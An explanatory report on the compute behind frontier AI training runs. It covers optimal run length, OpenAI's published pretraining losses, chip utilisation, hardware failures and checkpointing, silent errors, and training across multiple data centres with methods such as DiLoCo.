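A lab could get the same 2.7e26 FLOP from 25,000 H100s in a year. But Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that runs that start later outperform very long ones because they use better chips and algorithms. They put the maximum useful length at 14 to 15 months.

The argument is easiest to follow with a fixed finishing date. Suppose a lab chooses its chips and methods on the first day and can't change them afterwards. Each extra month of training adds compute, but it also means starting a month earlier with worse technology. If progress in chips and methods together grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, the useful compute from a run of *d* years is proportional to:

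*d* × e^(−*g* × *d*)

This is largest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI has since updated the estimate, using annual gains of 1.35-fold in chip cost-effectiveness and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency. Together these give about 4-fold progress a year, so *g* = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit is shorter than in the 2022 estimate because the estimated rate of progress is higher. By the same formula, the 2022 estimate corresponds to about 2.3-fold progress a year.

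The limit could be even shorter. Epoch AI finds in separate work on software progress that the compute needed for a given capability may fall tenfold or more each year, although the estimates are very uncertain. With tenfold yearly progress, the formula gives a limit of 4.6 months.

Actual runs are mostly shorter than the limit. Outside estimates usually put the largest ones at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. By the formula, a 90-day run gets two-thirds of the useful compute of an 8.6-month run that finishes on the same day, and it leaves the cluster free for more than five months of other work. That is a good trade for a lab short of chips. If the lab instead started the 90-day run immediately, it could release the model much earlier.

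The model is a simplification, since a lab can add new chips partway through a run. From a sample of 38 frontier models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year, which accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that trend continued, training runs would reach the maximum length in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Labs would then have to add chips faster to keep increasing compute at the same rate.

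### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year, even though OpenAI's total spending on development compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

Epoch AI illustrates the reason with round figures. A lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. Its training bill would fall from $202 million to $22 million, though the experiments needed to make the new methods work would offset some of the savings.

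OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or given a smaller model enough post-training to use as much compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had neither the time nor the experiment compute. Each trial takes more compute on a larger model, good tasks for reinforcement learning take time to build, and Anthropic was winning customers with better coding models. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

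This is an outside reconstruction, but figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 support the main point. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that the figures pair the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with a score on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
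| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run put it 10 points ahead of GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 was 22 points ahead with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. In early 2025, a lab deciding where to put its next chips therefore had a fairly clear reason to choose reinforcement learning over a larger pretraining run.

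Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief. It thought OpenAI's next flagship model would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5 once the company had learned to use post-training at a larger scale, though a shortage of training data or reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this.

### What the 2026 loss data means for planning

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that all labs should track this measure, but conceded that publishing it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached 0.732. These losses mean that the typical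 probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 48% for the unreleased model.

Most of the improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

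The older scaling laws predict the opposite. Under those laws, each step down in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so steady growth in compute should give slower and slower progress. As a rough calculation, if GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, in line with OpenAI's usual 100-fold increase per generation, then a tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.034. At that rate, going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.732 would take more than four more tenfold increases, or over 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's whole fleet grew only about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

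Compute alone can't explain the fall, so OpenAI must have found better methods or better data, unless something is wrong with the measurements. The scaling laws may still hold, because each one describes how a single training method improves with compute, and a better method has its own curve. A lab that planned a run using last year's curve would expect too little from a run of a given size, or make the run far larger than it needed for the model it wanted.

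OpenAI's chart plots loss against date rather than training FLOP, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods. Raschka wants to see loss plotted against training FLOP. That plot would also help anyone deciding how large a training run should be, because it would show how far the curve moved and whether it became steeper.

gw proposes a less dramatic explanation than a lasting change in the pace of research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Over the same period, the company had built up far more compute than its pretraining runs were using. A lab that fixes its problems and then applies all of its delayed improvements and spare chips would show a sudden drop in loss, even if research had gone at a steady pace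 all along.

The chart fits this account well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Even GPT-5.5 was only about level with the much older GPT-4.5. The later improvement looks more remarkable after these flat years than it would after steady progress.

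The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI tests its models on a small sample of its own code, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens contain 10% more text on average, an equally good model would have a 10% higher loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would hide progress in 2024, but it wouldn't produce a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

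The next few models should help settle the question. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach a loss in that range in about two and a half to four months at the 2026 rate, or about one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier rate. If the 2026 rate continues, labs have reason to keep training runs short, because a method chosen at the start could be well out of date by the end.

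## Why does a training run never get all the computing its chips could do?

A training run loses computing power in two ways. Even when everything works, its chips do useful arithmetic at well below their peak speed, and utilisation measures how far below. The run also stops for failures and then has to repeat some of its work. Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which it makes progress it keeps. The two losses multiply:

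useful FLOP = peak FLOP × utilisation × effective training time

The earlier example of 100,000 H100s training for 90 days at 35% utilisation gave 2.7e26 FLOP, but it assumed the run never stopped. At 90% effective training time, the total is 2.4e26. At 44%, which Meta calculated for ordinary methods on a cluster of that size, it is 1.2e26.

### Splitting a model across chips

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its parameters. The largest model in Meta's 2024 Llama 3 family has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The optimizer, the program that updates the parameters, also keeps records for every parameter. These take up about six times as much memory as the parameters themselves, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The total is 5.7 terabytes, or the memory of 71 H100s, not counting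 the intermediate results of each calculation.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta divided the work among 16,384 H100s. Meta first split each layer across eight chips (tensor parallelism), so each chip held a piece of every large table of parameters in that layer. These chips have to combine their results several times per layer, so Meta kept each group of eight inside one server, where the links are fastest. It then divided the layers into 16 stages (pipeline parallelism), with eight chips per stage, so one copy of the model used 128 chips.

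Finally, Meta split the data among 128 copies of the model. At the end of every step, the copies added up their gradients, the changes to the parameters that each one had calculated, and all made the same update. This exchange happens less often than the others, so it can use slower links. For the last part of training, on texts of 131,072 tokens, Meta also divided each text among 16 chips and cut the number of copies to eight.

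Sparse models are also split by expert, with different experts on different chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which covers NVIDIA's training software, calls this split the "fifth dimension" of parallelism. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. If too many tokens go to one expert, its chip falls behind and the others wait.

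### Why chips run below their peak speed

Splitting by layer leaves gaps. Chips at the last stage have nothing to do until the first data has passed through all the earlier stages. Labs shorten this wait by cutting the data into small batches and feeding them in one after another. With *p* stages and *M* small batches, each stage works for *M* time slots and waits for *p* − 1:

idle time ÷ working time = (*p* − 1) / *M*

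With 16 stages and 16 small batches, the chips would be idle for 15 slots for every 16 they worked, or 48% of the time. Meta reduced this by giving each stage several thin slices of the model instead of one thick block, so data reached the last stage sooner. With *p* stages, *M* small batches and *V* slices per stage, the ratio of idle to working time falls to (*p* − 1) / (*V* × *M*). Four slices per stage would cut the idle share to 19%.

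Adding chips can lower utilisation, partly because each copy of the model may get less text to process per step. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it kept the total text per step the same, so each copy got half as much, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Larger steps would have avoided the loss, but beyond a certain size they improve a model less per token.

Memory shortages also lead to extra arithmetic. A chip can save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. The usual measure of utilisation doesn't count this repeated work. If a lab recalculated everything, its chips would do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so utilisation couldn't exceed 75% even if the chips never paused. Meta freed enough memory to avoid recalculation on texts of 8,000 tokens.

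Communication takes longer as clusters spread out. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Meta cluster of about 100,000 chips, a message to another building takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta therefore exchanges only gradients between buildings. Slow communication is a harder problem for runs that span distant sites.

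A large cluster can still have high utilisation. In a test on 98,000 H100s, each chip did about 450 teraFLOP per second, or about 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The test used a dense model, which makes the work easier to divide. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which counts only the parameters each token activates, gives a utilisation of 21% for steady pretraining and 18% including the slow period after each restart. The 35% in the example is therefore a reasonable middle value, though a lab training a sparse model may do much worse.

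Slow machines also cause waiting, and they are harder to find than broken ones because they still work. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) used records of training jobs on one company's cluster to simulate how fast each job would have run without slow machines. Slow machines had noticeably delayed 42.5% of the jobs and wasted 10.4% of all chip-hours. All the jobs running at less than a third of their proper speed were large, and fewer than 3% of the workers in each were responsible. The slow operations were mostly calculations, so the cause was more likely to be faulty or badly configured servers than the network.

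Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because chips slowed down in the midday heat.

### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less well

Reinforcement learning has lower utilisation than pretraining because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, and writing is limited by memory speed. Suppose the chips reach 5% utilisation when writing and 35% when training. With the usual 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token and 6 to train on it, the relative times are:

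writing: 2 / 0.05 = 40

training: 6 / 0.35 = 17

Writing the attempts takes 70% of the time, and overall utilisation is 8 / 57, or 14%. The two rates are assumptions, but the 70% share is realistic, because writing took 50% to 76% of each training step in the workloads that *TAILROLL* (2026) measured.

The uneven length of attempts wastes more time. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a batch of 512 attempts in which 80% ended within 3,000 tokens, while the longest 5% could run up to the token limit. In an example from *BatchGen* (2026) with 256 attempts on 16 chips, eight or fewer attempts were still running for 30% to 80% of the writing time, which left at least half the chips idle. *TAILROLL* found that the groups of chips writing attempts were idle for 17% to 57% of the writing phase.

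A lab can recover some of this time by training on finished attempts while other chips generate new ones. The new attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can make learning less stable. The chips generating attempts also still sit idle some of the time. *TAILROLL* reduces this idle time by moving unfinished attempts to less busy chips, and *BatchGen* reduces it by spreading each of the last long attempts over several chips.

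### How often large runs fail

Meta's Llama 3 report is still one of the most detailed public accounts of failures in a frontier run. The run stopped 466 times over 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for maintenance or changes to the run, and the other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 | 35% |
| High-bandwidth memory on the chip | 72 | 17% |
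| Other chip faults | 48 | 11% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The shares here are calculated from the counts. Meta printed 30.1% for faulty chips, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. It also printed 58.7% for all chip problems, but the counts add up to 64%.

The run had an unexpected failure every 3.1 hours because it used so many chips and needed all of them at once. That rate works out to one failure per chip every 5.8 years, so it doesn't indicate poor hardware. Meta still kept effective training time above 90%. Its staff had to step in significantly only three times, and software handled the other failures.

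Failure rates have fallen since Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 unexpected ones for Llama 3. Its effective training time was 95% to 97%. Problems with the chips' memory had become the most common cause of interruptions, at 23%, while the share caused by faults in the chips' arithmetic had fallen to 7%, partly because Meta removed malfunctioning chips more aggressively.

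### How often to save

After a failure, a run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save can hold up training. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of the best interval between saves, a result J. W. Young first published in 1974.

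Let *S* be the time a save holds up training, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the time between saves. The run makes *M*/*T* saves between failures, and a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. The time lost per failure is therefore:

*S* × *M* / *T* + *T* / 2

Dividing by *M* gives the share of time lost:

*S* / *T* + *T* / (2*M*)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

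−*S* / *T*² + 1 / (2*M*) = 0

*T* = √(2 × *S* × *M*)

At this interval the two terms are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes, so the total loss is √(2*S*/*M*). The table applies the formula to Llama 3's failure rate and to 100,000 chips that each fail as often as Llama 3's did. The last column adds the time lost to a ten-minute restart after every failure. The formula leaves out restart time because it doesn't depend on how often the run saves.

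| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval, one-minute save | Loss, one-minute save | Loss, one-second save | Extra loss from restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% | 3.3% | 33% |

The loss from saving and repeating work grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the loss from restarts grows in direct proportion to that number. On the largest clusters, a lab therefore gains more from faster restarts than from a better interval between saves. Llama 3's saves must have held up training for less than a minute, since one-minute saves alone would have wasted more than the 10% Meta lost in total.

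The assumption that a failure destroys half the work done between saves seems to hold on average. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 abnormal stops in training on 504 chips. In the stage whose save interval it reports, the run saved every 2.2 hours and lost an average of 0.98 hours per stop. Individual losses varied widely because operators tended to stop the run just after a save, while unexpected failures could destroy two to three hours of work.

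Errors that take a long time to detect are a bigger problem for the formula, because if a fault goes unnoticed for longer than the interval between saves, the latest checkpoint may already contain the damage. Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint and show that the best interval is then slightly longer than the time needed to detect an error.

### Faster saves and faster repairs

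A save needs to hold up training only briefly, while the chips copy their data to the server's ordinary memory. The chips can then resume training while the server stores the data elsewhere. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a system that does this after every training step. In tests on up to 16,384 chips, each save held up training for 0.04 seconds or less and reduced speed by under 0.9%. A standard method that pauses training took 7 to 13 seconds per save and, when used at every step, cut speed to about 40% of normal. ByteDance also keeps backup copies on machines that are unlikely to fail at the same time as those holding the originals.

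Google had already kept copies of the model in memory when training its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that recovering from an intact copy raised the productive share of time from 85% in earlier work to 97% in its largest job.

When a lab saves a run's progress at every step, a failure destroys very little work, and most of the remaining delay comes from finding the fault and restarting. *SCOUT* (2026) therefore identifies diagnosis as the new bottleneck. Many faults produce a clear error message, but when a job freezes without one, standard software may wait ten minutes before timing out. Wan and colleagues report that regular checks at ByteDance find a frozen chip driver in 10 seconds and a failed network card in 30. Harder cases can still take much longer, and engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to trace a single freeze by hand.

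When the evidence points to a group of eight machines, ByteDance often removes all eight rather than looking for the one or two that are usually faulty. That leaves a few good machines idle for a while but gets thousands of others working again. Meta uses more precise software that tracks which chips are waiting for which others and follows the chain back to the source. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Smaller developers use simpler methods. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off if no training step finishes within three minutes.

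The run then needs replacement machines. ByteDance keeps enough spares ready to cover 99% of cases. A job on 1,024 machines needs only four. This made restarts up to 11 times as fast as returning the whole job to the queue. *PHOENIX* (2026) connects a spare machine without restarting the job, though its developers have yet to test it at larger scale.

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that Google's Ironwood system, which links 9,216 TPUs, can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep the other 1,024 as spares. Optical switches can connect a spare block of 64 chips from anywhere in the system. Effective training time doesn't account for spares, so a lab that leaves many chips waiting can report a high figure while using its fleet poorly.

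ByteDance achieved up to 97% effective training time in a three-month run on 9,600 chips, even though its engineers repeatedly stopped the run to install faster code. These changes raised utilisation by 25% in that run and by 58% in a separate run with a sparse model. In tests on 16,384 chips, installing new code took about a minute, so a change that makes training only 1% faster would recover that time in under two hours. A lab that tried to maximise effective training time alone would miss such improvements.

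### Continuing on fewer chips

Training can also continue without the failed part of the cluster. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, in which hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's software dropped the affected block of chips within tens of seconds and continued at about 97% of full speed until the block recovered. Without this method, each failure would have meant waiting ten minutes or more for healthy machines.

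The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Rearranging the system took about half of the rest, and rare cases in which the method failed took the other half. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats that engineers ordered while fixing problems with the model, so only about 89% of the time went to new progress. Jouppi and colleagues cite the 93% figure, which better measures the hardware's reliability, but the 89% figure is closer to effective training time.

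Meta's test on 98,000 chips shows how much this method matters on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes and that an ordinary restart would take 10 minutes. That would leave 8 useful minutes out of every 18, or 44%, before subtracting any work the run has to repeat. Opening the connections between chips takes about 200 seconds at this size, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 chips.

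Their alternative divides the cluster into 12 copies of the model with 8,192 chips each. When a chip fails, only its copy restarts, while the other 11 carry on. The returning copy fetches the current parameters from its neighbours and contributes a gradient of zero in its first exchange, which brings it level with the others without making them wait for it to catch up. With three minutes of full stoppage per failure and seven minutes on 11 copies, effective training time is:

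(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 80% figure is a little optimistic. In the one full-scale test, the run stopped for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the copy returned, which would give about 72%. Reaching 80% depends on removing two 45-second delays, one caused by a bug and the other by a system that prevents sudden changes in power use. Meta had found fixes for both but hadn't repeated the test.

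The assumed failure rate matters even more. If chips failed as often as they did in Meta's 32,000-chip job, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 50 minutes. Effective training time would then be 80% with ordinary restarts and about 93% with the new method of continuing on fewer chips. The new method is clearly better at both failure rates, but the claim that ordinary restarts waste more than half of a 100,000-chip cluster depends on the estimate of a failure every 18 minutes.

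Dropping a copy also leaves some steps with less data, which could harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 chips by repeatedly removing copies during training on 500 billion tokens. The results fluctuated after each failure but finished about the same as in normal training. This is encouraging, but nobody has made the same comparison on a full-sized run.

Google has simulated much larger clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which separate groups of chips train their own copies of the model and never wait for one another. A central program regularly merges updates from the groups that are ready, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. The table shows the simulated share of chip time spent on useful training steps.

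| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, stops after each failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group, continues on fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 16 independent groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, almost six times as often as in the Llama 3 run, so current clusters should do better than the table's figures. The drawback is that the copies drift apart between merges, but in experiments on real clusters of only thousands of chips, the finished models performed about as well as those from ordinary training.

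### Silent errors

Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without an error message. Because all copies of the model combine their gradients, one wrong result can spread to every chip within one step. Google expected such errors to affect its first Gemini run every week or two.

Numerical problems cause few interruptions but take a long time to trace. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, they caused 37 of 678 interruptions. All 37 came from seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to more than ten million. Standard tests often miss the responsible chips. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of them.

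When training Gemini 2.5, Google immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the results chip by chip, because a healthy chip should give exactly the same answer twice. Google repeated about 0.25% of the run's steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about one in every 6,700 steps of the run. This let Google find a bad chip within minutes instead of many hours. Ironwood chips also repeat a random sample of their own calculations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle, so the checks don't slow training down. These checks have found defective chips that every other test had missed.

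## Can one training run use several sites or several kinds of chip?

A training run can use several sites, and Google has trained frontier models this way since its first Gemini models in 2023. The sites need very fast links unless the lab uses a newer method that exchanges updates less often. The largest published run with such a method used about 5e23 FLOP. Chips from different makers are harder to combine in one run, and the published trials are small.

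Labs want to split runs across sites partly because, as Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains, large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one facility. Labs also get chips at different places and times. Anthropic's are spread across several suppliers' data centres, and Google DeepMind's article *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) points out that new chips don't reach every site at once. Even a cluster of 100,000 chips fills several buildings. In the Meta cluster that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the links between buildings can carry only about a third of what the chips could send at full speed.

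### The bandwidth problem

When a lab splits a run between two sites, each site usually trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data. After every step the sites combine their gradients, which contain one number per parameter. For the earlier example of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, at two bytes per number, each site has to send:

1.5 trillion × 2 bytes = 3 terabytes = 24 terabits

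This takes 24 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second and about a quarter of a second over 100 terabits per second.

The example run trains on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. At 63 million tokens per step, the most DeepSeek used for its V3 model, it would take about 476,000 steps of 16 seconds each. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates slightly longer steps, of 20 to 26 seconds, for two other large models. If the chips waited for every exchange, the slower link would lengthen the run from 90 days to 222, while the faster one would add little more than a day.

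Chips can start the exchange early by sending the gradients of the last layers while they are still working on the earlier ones. But they still have to wait if the exchange takes longer than the whole step. The example needs a link of at least 1.5 terabits per second to keep the exchange within one step.

Distance adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so a round trip takes 10. Sites that far apart lose a trivial 10 milliseconds per training step if they exchange everything at once, but 10 seconds per step if they make 1,000 small exchanges and wait for each one.

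*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 chips, with two sites combining their gradients layer by layer. At distances under 10 kilometres, nearly all the communication overlapped with computation. At 1,000 kilometres, training on H100s took 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometres. On the older A100s, which are slower and so leave more time for each exchange, it took 4 times as long. The simulation probably exaggerates the slowdown because it assumes that chips calculate at their peak speed, and it comes from Corning, which makes optical fibre. Still, it shows why labs that train over long distances should send data in a few large exchanges.

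### Fast links between sites

Google keeps the most demanding communication inside each pod, a group of thousands of closely linked TPUs. *Gemini* reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first-generation Gemini models, on pods in several data centres. Each pod split the model among its own chips, and the pods exchanged gradients over Google's network. *Gemini 2.5* describes the same approach with newer pods of 8,960 chips.

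These runs show that the method works for frontier models, but they may not have covered long distances. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites in the first Gemini run and the distance between them are unknown. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, estimates that Gemini 2.5 was trained on 2 to 20 pods and guesses that they were in 2 to 4 buildings near each other.

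Microsoft's sites are much farther apart. In November 2025 the company linked its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. It had added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the US in the previous year. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites working on one training job. But the company's technical account also emphasises moving different kinds of work between sites, and it doesn't give a link speed or name any model trained across both. According to TechInformed, the network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team and its Copilot products.

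There is some evidence of other multi-site runs. A presentation by Kryś, Sharma and Egan lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as runs that used several data centres. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's study estimates how large a training run this approach could support with fast links. In its scenario, a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The plants could together power about 3.7 million GB200 chips, enough to complete a run of 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. That run would be about 100 times as large as the largest at the time.

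The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per step, the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 5 seconds. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5% to each step, or 250 milliseconds. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits), so with links of 6 petabits per second:

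1.15 / 6 = 0.19 seconds to send the data

4,800 km × 5 microseconds = 0.024 seconds of delay

The total is about 0.22 seconds. Even with no overlap between communication and arithmetic, the run would take less than five extra days.

Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the whole ring of links would cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres. That looks too low, because the estimate covers fibre, installation and switches but not the transceivers that send and receive the light. At 800 gigabits per second each, the ring would need about 345,000 transceivers. If they cost $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion, or 4% of the construction cost, so the network would still be affordable.

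Reliability and permits may be bigger obstacles than bandwidth. Each added link can fail, and a developer would have to get permits from many local authorities. A future training method might also need more communication than the network could carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split runs only when they can't get enough power in one place.

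### Exchanging updates less often

A lab without such fast links can let each site train alone for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same model and gets its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
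4. The sites average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model and starts again.

The sites still exchange one number per parameter, but only once every *H* steps. The table shows how long the 90-day example would take across two sites if the chips stopped computing during every exchange.

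| Link speed, terabits per second | Time per exchange | Exchange every step | Exchange every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240 seconds | 1,413 days | 134 days |
| 1 | 24 seconds | 222 days | 94 days |
| 10 | 2.4 seconds | 103 days | 90 days |
| 100 | 0.24 seconds | 91 days | 90 days |

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues. This lowers the peak load on the link and removes most of the remaining wait. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the newest version and the one used in Google's failure simulations, no site waits for another.

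Charles and colleagues measured how much worse a model gets when its copies drift apart between exchanges made every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so a positive number means a worse model.

| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
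| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

With two copies, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale, but with four copies the penalty stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters. By their scaling law for ordinary training, offsetting a 0.3% penalty takes about 6% more compute, and offsetting the 1.1% penalty seen with eight copies takes about 25% more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that eight copies need 1.5 times the compute, but its baseline is a single copy trained with DiLoCo, which did better than ordinary training. If these results hold for much larger models, a lab with two to four large sites would therefore lose little.

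Google has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard says this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have been. In Google's tests, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports more mixed results after further training. A 5-billion-parameter model scored 18.6% on a knowledge test, against 21.4% for the ordinarily trained version, but did much better on maths.

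The same paper tests what happens when extra chips become available for part of a run. With four times as many chips for half of the work, Decoupled DiLoCo cut training time by 38%, about the most possible. Ordinary training saved only 20%, and with smaller additions it was slower than with no extra chips, because moving the model to new sites took too long. Decoupled DiLoCo would suit a lab that gains capacity a little at a time, although the test model had only 2 billion parameters.

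Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model in these trials outside the frontier labs, as described in *Covenant-72B*. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. One organisation coordinated all the sites in the runs above, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls distributed training, whereas this run let anyone with suitable chips join over the internet. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. They made each exchange more than 146 times smaller by sending only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, at two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates.

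On a broad knowledge test, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, including a common-sense test (80.6% against 84.3%). The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. The run took about 4.8e23 FLOP, less than a 500th of the 2.7e26 example.

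*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. Its loss was about 6% higher than that of a model trained in one place, a much larger gap than in Google's experiments. Methods that save bandwidth may reduce quality unless labs tune them carefully.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

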